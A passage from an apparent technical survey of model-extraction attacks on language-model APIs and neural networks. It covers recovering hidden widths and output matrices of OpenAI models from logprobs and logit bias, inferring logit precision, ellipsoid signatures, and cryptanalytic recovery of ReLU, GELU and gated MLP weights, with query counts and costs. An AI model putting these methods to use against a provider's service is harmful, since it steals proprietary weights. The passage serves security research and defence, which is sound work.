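| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | Not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | Not attempted |

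OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. This is stronger evidence that the method works than the tests on open models, because the researchers did not know the answers beforehand. Until then, outsiders had mostly guessed the sizes of OpenAI's models by comparing their benchmark scores with those of models of known size.

The evidence for recovering the matrices is narrower. Carlini and colleagues write in one sentence that both attacks worked on all five models, but their results table gives a recovered matrix only for ada and babbage, two small models from the GPT-3 family. They did not try to recover the other three matrices, to keep those weights secure, and estimated the costs from the size of each model. They compared the two recovered matrices with OpenAI's actual weights, after the same alignment step as in the tests on open models, and the errors were about as large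 as those for GPT-2.

*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on commercial model services, repeats the estimate that recovering the matrix of "gpt-3.5-turbo" would cost under $2,000. That estimate is for the instruct version, and the chat version, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, would have cost four times as much.

Finding the width takes fewer queries than recovering the matrix because it doesn't require logits for the whole vocabulary. For ada, finding the width took fewer than 2 million queries, and recovering the matrix took fewer than 20 million. Finding the width of each GPT-3.5 model took fewer than 40 million.

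OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the two GPT-3.5 widths. It had already retired the other three models, so revealing their widths did no harm. The researchers eventually deleted all the data from the attack. They deleted the GPT-3.5 logprobs before devising their test for telling LayerNorm from RMSNorm, so they could run it on ada and babbage but not on GPT-3.5.

### A second estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo

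Finlayson and colleagues did publish a number. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 between 1 and 19 February 2024. This was a different version from the two that Carlini and colleagues tested.

The API could return slightly different answers to the same query, and they suspected this was because OpenAI was running several copies of the model on different hardware. If so, a logit vector assembled from thousands of queries could mix results from different copies. To prevent this, they left the two most likely tokens unbiased in every query. The difference between these tokens' logprobs doesn't depend on the biases given to other tokens, but it varies slightly from copy to copy, so they could use it to identify which copy produced each answer.

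This precaution requires more queries because it leaves only three of the five places for new tokens, and the user has to keep querying until one copy has supplied a complete set. For a model with a width of 4,096 and four copies, Finlayson and colleagues estimated about 133,000 queries per complete output instead of 25,000. The cost of finding the whole subspace rises from $512 to $2,724.

The singular values of the outputs dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. But Finlayson and colleagues concluded that the true width was probably 4,096, the nearest power of two below that range, because developers have traditionally chosen powers of two. They attributed the higher measurement to outputs corrupted by errors in either their own code or OpenAI's.

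A corrupted output raises the measured width because a vector of wrong numbers almost never lies in the model's d-dimensional subspace. It adds an extra direction, which no number of correct outputs can remove. Suppose that in the four-token example, a faulty script recorded the third logit vector as (3, 3, 3, 8) instead of (3, 3, 3, 2). The three vectors would have rank 3, although the width is 2. A badly wrong vector can produce a singular value as large as the genuine ones, unlike rounding, which produces tiny ones. If 504 outputs were corrupted, each in a different way, a model with a width of 4,096 would appear to have a width of 4,600.

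That would mean about one output in twelve was wrong, and Finlayson and colleagues did not identify the faulty ones. The argument from powers of two is also weak, because the confirmed widths of babbage-002 (1,536) and GPT-2 XL (1,600) are not powers of two. The raw range also contains a fairly round number, 4,608, which is nine times 512. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed any width for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the published evidence supports an upper limit of about 4,650 better than it supports 4,096. In their 2025 paper, Finlayson and colleagues used 4,650 as an upper limit to estimate the cost of a further attack.

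They also inferred from a width of 4,096 that GPT-3.5 Turbo probably used about 7 billion parameters for each token. This estimate is no more certain than the width.

### Getting all the logits from d of them

Once a user knows the subspace, they need only d logits from each new logit vector to recover the rest. Each new vector is a weighted sum of d known ones, and the d logits are enough to find the weights.

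In the four-token example, suppose the user has already collected (2, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 2, 1). For a new prompt, the user queries only the first two logits, which are 3 and 3. The weights a and b of the two known vectors must satisfy 2a + b = 3 and 3b = 3, so both are 1. Adding the known vectors gives (3, 3, 3, 2), whose last two entries are the logits the user didn't query. When the service returns logprobs, the user works with differences from a reference token and therefore needs d + 1 logprobs.

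Finlayson and colleagues introduced this shortcut in their 2024 paper. For a model with a width d of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, it reduces the number of queries the reference-token method needs for a complete output from 25,000 to about 1,000. It also helps with text-only services, where each logit takes as many queries as before but the user needs far fewer logits. The lower bound of Carlini and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it treats the logits as independent, whereas here the first d logits determine the rest.

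The shortcut doesn't reduce the number of queries needed to recover the output matrix, because the user must first collect d complete outputs to learn the subspace. But one person can collect these and share the subspace with everyone else. The shortcut helps most with tasks that need many complete outputs, such as training an imitation or reconstructing hidden prompts. Nazir and colleagues calculated that for GPT-3.5 Turbo, their prompt reconstruction method would need about 4,600 logprobs per token position instead of 100,277, so it could use 21 positions and still need fewer logprobs than the older method did for one. They ran their experiments on open Llama models, where d + 100 randomly chosen tokens gave better results than the first d in the vocabulary. This is probably because some of the first d tokens have nearly dependent rows in W, so their logits don't determine the rest accurately.

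### Number formats from 20 logprobs

Logprobs also reveal something about how a provider runs its model, even without logit bias. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (ICLR 2026), Zhang, Rando and colleagues worked out the number format of a model's logits from a single API call.

Providers can store numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time, and rarely disclose whether they do. The 32-bit format FP32 can represent numbers near 1 in steps of about 0.0000001. The 16-bit format BF16 has only 65,536 values, which are about 0.008 apart near 1, so logits in BF16 lie on a coarse grid. To get logprobs, the service computes a constant in FP32 and subtracts it from the logits, which moves them off the grid. The constant is the same for all 20 logprobs in an answer, so the user can search for a number that moves them all back onto the grid when added.

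*precision extraction*, a blog post on the same work, gives an example with three logprobs of approximately −1.0124, −2.3718 and −2.8288. Adding the constant 3.1374 gives, after allowing for rounding, 2.125, 0.765625 and 0.30859375, which BF16 can represent exactly. The first logit must be one of the 65,536 BF16 values, and each of these implies one candidate for the constant, so a program can test every candidate on the other 19 logprobs within milliseconds. The program starts with the coarsest format and moves to finer ones until a candidate fits. Twenty logits from a much finer format are very unlikely to all fit a coarse grid by accident.

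Zhang and colleagues tried this with 100 prompts on each of ten commercial models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini 2.0 models appeared to use FP32 logits. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions appeared to use BF16. For each model, at least 97 of the 100 prompts indicated the same format. The providers have not confirmed these results.

The BF16 findings are more convincing than the FP32 ones because FP32 is the default conclusion when no coarser format fits. A provider that computes logits in BF16 and then rescales them in FP32 would also appear to use FP32 logits. The method shows the format only at the last step before the softmax, so a model with FP32 logits may still store its weights in 8 bits.

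### Since 2024

Nobody seems to have published a recovery of weights from a deployed commercial language model in 2025 or 2026. *From Models to Services*, published in November 2026, still relies on the 2024 experiments on OpenAI's models when it discusses exact extraction. In 2025, Finlayson and colleagues estimated the price of a further step against babbage-002 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they carried it out only on small models with public weights.

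*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) examines what a user can learn from services that return less. It covers a model's architectural properties, such as its dimensions, but not the values of its weights.

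## How close can logits come to the true output matrix?

The attacks on OpenAI's models recovered W·G, the output matrix multiplied by an unknown invertible matrix G. At a width of 4,096, G has about 16.8 million entries. With enough further queries, a user could in principle remove half of this uncertainty. The other half is a rotation of the hidden states, which does not affect any output.

### Why no query can reveal the rotation

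Carlini and colleagues proved this by constructing a second model that has a different W but gives the same outputs. The construction is simplest for a transformer without normalization steps. Take any invertible d-by-d matrix S, and change the weights so that the second model holds Sx wherever the first holds a hidden state x:

- Multiply every vector in the token table by S, which turns each initial hidden state x into Sx.
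- Replace every matrix M that reads the hidden state, in attention or in an MLP, with M S⁻¹. It then computes M S⁻¹ S x = M x, so the nonlinear functions inside the layers receive the same numbers as before.
- Multiply by S every matrix that writes a result back. A part that used to add u to x now adds Su to Sx, which makes S(x + u).
- Replace W with W S⁻¹. The logits are then W S⁻¹ S h = W h.

Both models give the same logits for every prompt, so a cleverer choice of prompts can't tell them apart.

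Normalization rules out most choices of S. RMSNorm divides a hidden state by a number proportional to its length, and most matrices change the lengths of different vectors by different factors. Suppose S doubles the first entry of every vector. It turns (3, 4), which has length 5, into (6, 4), which has length 7.2, but leaves (0, 5) unchanged. The next matrix can undo the doubling after normalization, but the first vector will then be 69 percent as long as in the original model, while the second will have its full length. Because this error varies from prompt to prompt, no fixed change to the weights can correct it.

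A rotation preserves lengths, so rotating a vector and then normalizing it gives the same result as normalizing it and then rotating it. The four changes therefore still work if S is a rotation (here including reflections, which also preserve lengths). RMSNorm usually multiplies each entry by a learned scale, but one can merge these scales into the next matrix beforehand. LayerNorm subtracts the average entry, so it treats the direction (1, 1, …, 1) differently from all others, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. With LayerNorm, the rotation must therefore also preserve or reverse that direction.

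*QuaRot* (2024) uses this symmetry to make models easier to run with 4-bit numbers. It rotates a model's weights and hidden states, relying on a theorem that the rotation doesn't change the output.

Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, counts d(d − 1)/2 free numbers in the rotation, or about 8.4 million for a width of 4,096. The proof applies only to users who see just the outputs, since anyone who could read h would notice the rotation.

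The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but rounding can leak information that would otherwise stay hidden. Chen and Gong (2026) demonstrated this in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* for a different symmetry, the constant that all logits share and that cancels in the softmax. Computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones, so the effect of a logit bias can depend slightly on the logit's actual size. Using only logit bias and the returned tokens, they recovered the original values of two logits in at most 52 queries. For one small model, they also recovered the average row of the output matrix, which logprobs computed in exact arithmetic would hide, but they did not recover G.

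### From a sphere to an ellipsoid

The normalization that limits G also lets the user learn more about W. After the last normalization step, all hidden states have the same length, so they lie on a sphere. Multiplying by W stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and every logit vector lies on its surface. Carlini and colleagues showed how to recover W up to a rotation by finding this ellipsoid.

Take the four-token model again, where the rows of W are (2, −1), (0, 3), (1, 1) and (1, 0), and suppose it now normalizes its hidden states to length 1. Then h₁² + h₂² = 1, and the first two logits are z₁ = 2h₁ − h₂ and z₂ = 3h₂. Solving for h₁ and h₂ and substituting gives the equation of an ellipse:

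9z₁² + 6z₁z₂ + 5z₂² = 36.

The user doesn't know W, but can find the same ellipse from the outputs by solving a z₁² + b z₁z₂ + c z₂² = 1 for a, b and c. Each output gives one linear equation in a, b and c. If the first two logits are (2, 0) for one prompt, (−1, 3) for another and (0.4, 2.4) for a third, then a = 1/4, b = 1/6 and c = 5/36, which gives the equation above divided by 36.

Let B be the matrix made of the first two rows of W. The ellipse is the set of points where zᵀ(B Bᵀ)⁻¹z = 1, so the user can calculate B Bᵀ from a, b and c. Its entries are the dot products of the rows: 5 for the first with itself, 9 for the second with itself, and −3 for the first with the second. The −3 replaces the incorrect value of +3 given by the same two rows of W·G.

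Cholesky factorization, a standard method, then finds two rows with these dot products, (2.24, 0) and (−1.34, 2.68). They are the true rows, (2, −1) and (0, 3), rotated by the same angle. The other two rows of W follow from the linear relations the user already knows. Only the angle, a single number, remains unknown, which agrees with Khilar's formula for d = 2.

In a real model, the user recovers W with the learned scales of the last normalization step merged into it. The user can't separate W from the scales using outputs alone, because doubling a scale and halving the matching column of W leaves the logits unchanged. A user working from logprobs gets the centred version of W.

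### How many outputs the fit needs

Many normalization steps also add a learned bias, which moves the centre of the ellipsoid away from zero. The equation then has a linear term for each of the d coordinates as well as the d(d + 1)/2 squares and products. The user therefore needs at least d(d + 3)/2 outputs, one for each unknown. For d = 4,096, that is 4,096 × 4,099 / 2 = 8,394,752 outputs, about 2,050 times as many as W·G requires.

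The only published tests are on small models. Carlini and colleagues ran the method on Pythia-14M and reported that it worked. Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tested it on a model with 1 million parameters and a width of 64. They found that the original fitting procedure sometimes failed on small models. Normalization steps add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which leaves the hidden states slightly inside the sphere. Because the procedure looks for any surface with a quadratic equation, it could then return one that isn't an ellipsoid. They switched to a procedure that can only return ellipsoids, and the ellipsoid it found closely matched the true one in centre, shape and orientation. The same constant made its axes slightly too short, and adding more outputs didn't remove this error. The constant has less effect in larger models.

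Khilar tested the method on an artificial model, also with a width of 64, and recovered W up to a rotation with an error of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, the limit of 64-bit arithmetic. Adding random noise to the logits increased the error in W in proportion to the noise. The estimated width stayed correct even when the noise was about as large as the logits.

Finlayson and colleagues also estimated what it would cost to collect enough outputs for larger models, using OpenAI's prices from September 2025.

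| Model | Width | Outputs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1,180,415 | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper limit) | 10,813,574 | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B, if it cost as much as GPT-4 Turbo | 8,192 | 33,558,527 | $16,487,421 |

These counts assume LayerNorm, which reduces the ellipsoid's dimension by one. Llama uses RMSNorm, so it would need about 8,000 more outputs, which hardly changes the cost. For babbage-002, the estimated cost is 88 times Carlini and colleagues' $12 estimate for W·G.

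The costs are high partly because the API returns only a few logprobs per query. For a model of width d, the user needs d logits from each of about d²/2 outputs, so the number of queries grows slightly faster than d³. A service that returned full logits at every token position would remove most of this cost. At a width of 4,096, about 8,400 prompts of 1,000 tokens each would then supply enough outputs.

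### How hard the fit is to compute

The user must then solve about d²/2 equations in as many unknowns. Standard methods take time proportional to the cube of the number of unknowns, and so to the sixth power of the width, which means doubling the width multiplies the time by 64. Finlayson and colleagues timed their program on 64 processors for widths from 8 to 256 and extrapolated to estimate 4 years for babbage-002, 254 years for a Llama model with about 8 billion parameters, and 16,167 years for Llama 3 70B.

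Finlayson and colleagues warn that these time estimates are only meant to give an intuition. The estimates don't exactly follow the sixth power of the width. If they did, and the 8-billion-parameter model took 254 years, babbage-002 would take less than one. They are also for one program on modest hardware. Cubing 8.4 million gives about 6 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, far fewer than developers use to train a large language model. Memory may be the greater obstacle, since the full system of equations for a width of 4,096 has about 70 trillion coefficients, which take up 560 terabytes at 64-bit precision. Finlayson and colleagues found that memory requirements ruled out graphics processors for large models, and that approximate methods ruined the accuracy of the result.

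The work grows only polynomially, as a fixed power of the width, while the work of attacking good encryption grows exponentially with the length of the key. The estimate is also based on the best algorithms now known, and nobody has proved that faster ones don't exist.

### The ellipsoid as a signature

Finlayson and colleagues propose using the ellipsoid to identify a model's outputs because it is so hard to find. Outputs that lie in a model's image are easy to fake, but they know of no way to fake one that lies on the ellipsoid without finding the ellipsoid first, though they have not ruled one out.

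They tested the idea on outputs from four open models (Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT OSS), after adjusting each model's outputs to fit the images of the others. Each model's own outputs were several orders of magnitude closer to its ellipsoid than any other model's outputs were. The check even distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the last version saved before it.

A provider could give its ellipsoid to a trusted third party, who could then settle disputes about whether the model had produced a harmful answer. The third party would not need the prompt or the rest of the weights. The scheme only works if the service returns logprobs, and any change to W alters the signature. A forger could also rearrange saved genuine outputs into a different text. Finlayson and colleagues suggest detecting this by checking whether each output fits the text before it, since logprobs contain a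 lot of information about the prompt.

### What the order of the tokens reveals

A service could return even less, such as a list of tokens from most to least likely, without any numbers. If token 1 ranks above token 2, the user learns that token 1's logit is higher but not by how much, so a ranking gives only inequalities instead of the equations that logits would give.

A model can produce only a small share of all possible token rankings. In the four-token example, token 3 always ranks between tokens 1 and 2 because its logit is the average of theirs, so the model can produce only 8 of the 24 possible rankings without ties. Finlayson and colleagues (2026) calculate that a model with 32,000 tokens and a width of 400 can produce at most about 4 × 10²⁶⁰⁸ of the roughly 10¹³⁰²⁷¹ possible rankings. Another model is therefore very unlikely to be able to produce the same ranking by chance.

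Someone with a candidate for W can check whether it could have produced a given ranking. For an 8-billion-parameter model, one such check took two to three minutes. If someone claimed to have published a company's secret weights, a few rankings from the company's API could expose a fake.

The reverse problem, finding a matrix that could have produced given rankings, is much harder. Finlayson and colleagues proved that it is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. That problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so no algorithm can find such a matrix in every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

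Their proof needs only a width of 2. The rows of W are then points in a plane, and h is a direction in which to sort them. As h turns through half a circle, neighbouring points in the order swap places one pair at a time until the order has reversed. No arrangement of points can produce certain sequences of swaps, even though they look possible, and the smallest such sequence involves five points. Other researchers had already proved that telling the possible sequences from the impossible ones is this hard in general. A fast way to find a matrix from rankings would also solve that problem.

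The result concerns the worst case. Nobody knows how hard the problem is on average, and it might be easier for trained models. Finlayson and colleagues also tried to fit random matrices with 128 rows and a width of 64 by gradient descent. They generally failed with more than 50 rankings. With 48, they succeeded in three of five attempts, but none of the three fitted matrices could produce any of 2,000 further rankings from the true matrix.

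The proof also covers only exact matches to the rankings. A user can still approximate W by applying SVD to many complete rankings, as Finlayson and colleagues did with a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. A provider could make this harder by returning only the top of each ranking. For 50 of 100 rankings from the Pythia model, the top 370 tokens were enough to rule out a sister model trained on similar data. With up to about the top 16,000 tokens of each ranking, the approximation was still further from the true W than the sister model's output matrix was.

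A service may unintentionally reveal how tokens rank by likelihood. If users can ban tokens, they can ban the most likely one, see which token replaces it, ban that one too, and continue down the ranking.

### Weights stored in few bits

Carlini and colleagues suggest another way to remove the remaining ambiguity. Providers often store weights in 4 or 8 bits, which allow only 16 or 256 values. If W is stored this way, its entries lie on a grid of evenly spaced values, and almost any G would move them off the grid. The user could therefore look for the version of the recovered matrix whose entries all lie on the grid.

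In the four-token example, all the entries of W are whole numbers. After finding the ellipse, the user has the rows (2.24, 0) and (−1.34, 2.68) and looks for a rotation that makes all four entries whole. The first row has a squared length of 5, so it must consist of a 1 and a 2, in either order and each with either sign. For each of these eight possibilities, only one second row has the right length and angle. All eight solutions are the true matrix with its columns swapped or their signs flipped, which makes no practical difference.

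In two dimensions, the user can try every possibility, but with thousands of dimensions there are far too many. Carlini and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard in general. Some encryption systems rely on the difficulty of similar problems. The matrices of real models might be easier than the worst case, but Carlini and colleagues left this question to future work.

The recovered matrix also includes the learned scales of the normalization step, so each column's grid would have its own unknown spacing. And the idea may not apply to most models, because providers generally don't quantize the output matrix even when they quantize other weights, according to Finlayson and colleagues (2025).

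## Can queries to outputs alone reach the deeper layers?

In 2024 Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to the layers below the output matrix, because those layers are nonlinear. For a much simpler kind of network, cryptographers have recovered nearly all the weights in every layer from outputs alone. Each neuron in such a network takes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies ReLU. The last layer has no ReLU, and the network has no attention or normalization.

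### Reading a neuron from a change of slope

ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so a network built from it is piecewise linear. As the input moves along a straight line, the output changes at a constant rate until a neuron switches on or off, and then the rate jumps.

Suppose a network has a single neuron with one input, y = 3 · ReLU(2x − 4). The output is flat up to x = 2 and then rises with a slope of 6. To find where the slope changes, the user measures it at two distant inputs. If the two slopes differ, the neuron switches on or off between those inputs, and a binary search finds the point. The user learns that the neuron switches at 2 and that its input and output weights multiply to 6. They can't determine the individual weights, because multiplying the input weight and bias by any positive number and dividing the output weight by the same number leaves the output unchanged.

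With two inputs and a second neuron, the user also has to work out the ratio of the weights. Suppose the network computes

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 · ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) + 5 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

and the search has found the input (0, 1), where the first ReLU receives exactly zero. Such an input is a critical point of that neuron. The user takes a small step ε from it in some direction Δ, takes the same step backwards, and calculates

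D = [f(x + εΔ) + f(x − εΔ) − 2f(x)] / ε.

Everything linear around the point cancels, including the contribution of the second neuron, which is active on both sides. This leaves 3 · |2Δ₁ − Δ₂|.

The output at (0, 1) is 5. Steps of 0.1 forwards and backwards along x₁ give 6.1 and 4.5, so D = 6. Along x₂ they give 5.5 and 4.8, so D = 3, and the first weight is twice the second in magnitude. Along the diagonal (1, 1), D is 3. It would be 9 if the weights had the same sign, so the signs are opposite and the weights are proportional to (2, −1). With this scaling, the bias must be 1, because the ReLU's input is zero at (0, 1).

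A neuron with weights (−2, 1) and bias −1 would have given the same measurements, but it would be active on the other side of the line. To tell the two possibilities apart, the user moves in a direction that leaves the second neuron's value unchanged, such as (1, −1). A step of 0.1 in that direction raises the output from 5 to 5.9, and the opposite step leaves it at 5. The neuron is therefore active on the side reached by the first step, so its weights are proportional to (2, −1). In a larger network, there may be no direction that changes one neuron and leaves all the others alone, which makes the signs harder to determine.

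### Peeling off one layer at a time

After recovering the first layer, the user can calculate its outputs for any input and treat them as the inputs to the second layer. But the user can't choose these values freely, because the ReLUs turn many of them into zeros. A critical point of a second-layer neuron reveals only the weights that connect it to first-layer neurons active at that point. One point might give the first, second and fifth weights, and another the first, second and fourth. If the ratio of the first weight to the second is the same in both, the two points probably belong to the same neuron, and the user can combine their weights. The last layer is linear, so the user can recover it by solving linear equations.

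Two papers from 2020 established the approach for deep networks. Rolnick and Kording found that the boundaries between the linear pieces bend and cross in ways that reveal a network's architecture. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov noticed that ReLU networks resemble block ciphers, since both alternate linear and nonlinear steps that contain secret numbers. They adapted a standard attack on ciphers, which compares the outputs for slightly different inputs. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues report in *Navigating the Deep* (2025) that this attack recovered a network with 100,000 parameters from about 3 million queries in less than an hour.

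Their method tried every combination of signs for the neurons in a layer, which means 2ⁿ combinations for n neurons. *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga, 2020) pointed out that the number of queries grew only linearly but the computation grew exponentially. The attack never got beyond three hidden layers.

In 2024 Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a way to determine the signs of a network's weights in polynomial time. They tested it on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each, about 1.2 million parameters, but assumed that the user already knew every weight up to sign. Later that year Foerster and colleagues also ran the earlier step of finding the weights up to sign, on a network with eight layers of 16 neurons. After 36 hours they had recovered 6 of the 16 neurons in the fourth layer.

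### From three layers to eight

Liu and colleagues traced the failure to two faults in the step that recovers weights up to sign. One is that a critical point may give too few equations. If only two neurons in an early layer are active at that point, everything downstream can vary in only two independent ways, which is too few to determine three weights. In one of their networks, only about 6 percent of the fourth layer's critical points gave a unique answer. They instead kept all the possible answers from each point and looked for weights that fit several points at once, which made at least 90 percent of the points usable.

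The other fault is that a random search also finds critical points of neurons in deeper layers, and two points from the same deeper neuron can produce matching but wrong weights. To filter out these points, the user predicts where else the neuron's boundary should lie and checks the predictions with further queries. The boundary of a neuron in the current layer bends only where neurons in earlier layers switch, and the user already knows those neurons. If a prediction fails, the boundary has bent at an unknown neuron, so the point belongs to a deeper layer.

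With these repairs and a better way of determining signs, Liu and colleagues extracted two complete networks, each with eight hidden layers of eight neurons. One classified CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and the other MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On a desktop processor, the first took about 19.5 hours to extract and the second just under two. The attack failed at the seventh layer of a third network, which had 16 neurons per layer. Because of accumulated rounding errors, it recovered only 12 of that layer's neurons, all imprecisely.

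For the two complete extractions, Liu and colleagues report recovering 99.90 and 99.68 percent of the effective weights, those that can affect the output within the range of inputs they searched. These figures overstate recovery in the deeper layers because images have many pixels, so the first layer holds 98 percent of the weights in the photograph network and 93 percent in the digit network. In layers five to eight of the digit network, the share recovered was between 85 and 93 percent. Only about 73 to 75 percent of inputs relied entirely on recovered weights.

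### Weights that stay out of reach

Some weights are missing because the neurons that feed them are inactive wherever the user can measure. Consider

y = ReLU(ReLU(x) + 4 · ReLU(x − 5) − 2).

The outer neuron switches on at x = 2, where the second inner neuron outputs zero, so measurements at that critical point can't be used to find the weight of 4, even though it affects every output beyond x = 5. In a network this small, the user could calculate the weight from the slope beyond x = 5, but in a larger one, several neurons in the same layer contribute to that slope and the layer-by-layer method can't separate their contributions.

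Liu and colleagues call a weight unreachable if the neuron feeding it is never active at the receiving neuron's critical points, although both are active together elsewhere. If the feeding neuron is active at those critical points but only rarely, they call the weight query-intensive, because more queries will eventually find a suitable point. Weights between two neurons that are never active together can't affect the output, so nobody needs to recover them.

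In tests where the user already knew all the earlier layers exactly, the digit network with eight neurons per layer had 8 unreachable weights and 11 query-intensive ones with 3,000 critical points. Doubling the number of points reduced the query-intensive weights to 5 but left all 8 unreachable ones, and the share of inputs that relied only on recovered weights rose only from 74.1 to 74.8 percent. The network with 16 neurons per layer had no unreachable weights, and the same increase in points raised its share from 71 to 80 percent.

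This method cannot reach some weights, but Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) recovered them in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. They used critical points of neurons one layer deeper, where both neurons connected by a missing weight can be active.

### Labels alone, and unknown architectures

Ito and colleagues did this with much less information than Liu and colleagues had, because their target model returned only a label, such as the most likely digit, much as a language model at temperature zero returns only its most likely token.

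Labels have no slope, so the user works with the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. A binary search between two inputs with different labels finds a point on it. The boundary consists of flat pieces that meet where a neuron switches, and the user measures the change of direction at each bend instead of a change of slope. Measuring a piece's direction takes a separate search for each of the 784 pixels, and collecting these bends accounted for nearly all the queries.

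In 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues published a polynomial-time attack that uses only labels, but on trained networks they tested its sign step with access to the model's internal values. They later ran the whole attack from labels on an artificial network with specially arranged weights. Ito and colleagues determined the signs without new queries. A neuron's weights influence the direction of the boundary only on the side where the neuron is active, so the angle between the weights and the boundary varies more on that side. With 50 bends per neuron, this method got 506 of 510 signs right in a network with layers of 128 neurons, while the older method got 337 right from the same bends. Ito and colleagues supplied exact values for everything except the signs in that test, and the networks they extracted completely had only 16 neurons per layer.

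Those extractions recovered every neuron except ones that were active on at most 1 percent of inputs. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5 to 100 percent of 100,000 inputs, which were random noise rather than images.

All these attacks assume that the user knows the number of layers and neurons. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*. The user guesses a layer's width, starting from one neuron, and checks the guess against the weights into the next layer. If a layer has 20 neurons but the user has kept 23 candidates, the three false ones contribute nothing to the real output, so their weights into the next layer come out as zero. The user can also recognize the last hidden layer, because a neuron there changes the output's slope by the same factor at all its critical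 points. In earlier layers, the factor depends on which later neurons are active.

The attack recovered all the parameters to high precision in every network they tried. But the networks had only two or three hidden layers, and for three of them, one version of the attack was given the correct signs in advance.

| Attack | Inputs | Hidden layers | Queries | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, full outputs | 3,072 | 8 of 8 neurons | 930 million | 99.90% of effective weights |
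| Same | 784 | 8 of 8 neurons | 300 million | 99.68% of effective weights |
| Same | 784 | 8 of 16 neurons | 590 million | Stopped at layer 7, with 76% of that layer's effective weights |
| Ito and colleagues, labels only | 784 | 4 of 16 neurons | 5.3 billion | All neurons active on more than 1% of inputs |
| Same | 784 | 6 of 16 neurons | 106 billion | Same |
| Shen and colleagues, full outputs, unknown architecture | 784 | 2 of 64 neurons | 8 or 14 million, depending on the version | All parameters |

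Other groups have studied networks with more than plain ReLU layers. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied PReLU, a variant of ReLU with a second slope instead of a flat part, in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) covers convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images.

### Why language models are harder

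Every attack in the table relies on ReLU neurons, precise arithmetic inside the model, and the freedom to enter any real numbers as input. Production language models generally meet none of these conditions. Knowing the output matrix doesn't provide a starting point either, because the ReLU method works forwards from a known input, and a language model's logits reveal the last layer's output vector but not its input.

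Limited precision matters because calculating D involves subtracting nearly equal numbers. With a step of 0.001 in the two-input example, the change of slope along x₁ produces a difference of 0.006 between outputs of about 5. BF16 values near 5 are about 0.03 apart, so rounding would hide that difference. A longer step would help in the example, but in a large network it would cross the boundaries of other neurons.

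The need for high precision has become less of an obstacle. The label-based attack uses a binary search over inputs to make up for imprecise outputs, although Ito and colleagues still assume that the model computes precisely. Attacks on the smooth functions that transformers use instead of ReLU have also had some success against parts of these models that run at low precision.

GELU and SiLU, the usual activation functions, look like ReLU with the corner rounded off, so there is no critical point to find. But a smooth neuron's slope changes gradually, and this curvature also depends on its weights. If a neuron with weights w contributes c · φ(w·x) to an output, its curvature in direction Δ is c · φ″(w·x) · (w·Δ)². The output's curvature is the sum of these contributions from all the neurons. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) separates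 them by measuring the curvature of 16 outputs. Each output mixes the same neurons in different proportions, so a program can search for a single set of weight directions that fits all the measurements.

They applied this to the MLPs of small image-classifying transformers. With 8,193 queries to an MLP, they recovered its first-layer weight directions with an average cosine similarity to the true ones of 0.92 for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU. A cosine of 0.92 is an angle of about 23 degrees, so the recovered directions are good approximations but not exact. Rounding the MLP's outputs made the results much worse, but changing the step size brought the average back to 0.92.

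Many recent language models use a gated MLP, which multiplies the output of a smooth neuron by a second weighted sum of the same inputs. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, Shi and Fu (2026) also start from curvature, but determine the signs of the weights by querying both x and −x. Take f(x) = 3x · SiLU(2x). At 1 and −1 it gives 5.28 and 0.72, which average 3. If the weight inside SiLU were −2, the outputs would be −0.72 and −5.28, which average −3. Half the difference between the two outputs is 2.28 in both cases, so the user can find the size of the weight from the difference and its sign from the average.

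Shi and Fu tested the method on MLPs from Qwen, Llama and Gemma, three families of open language models. For six Qwen layers computed at high precision, the recovered versions reproduced the outputs with median errors below 0.001 percent, over all 1,024 inputs and 128 of the outputs. In four tests at lower precision, median errors were between 0.3 and 4.6 percent, and none of the recovered versions matched every stored weight. Smooth activation functions therefore no longer do much to protect an MLP that someone can query on its own.

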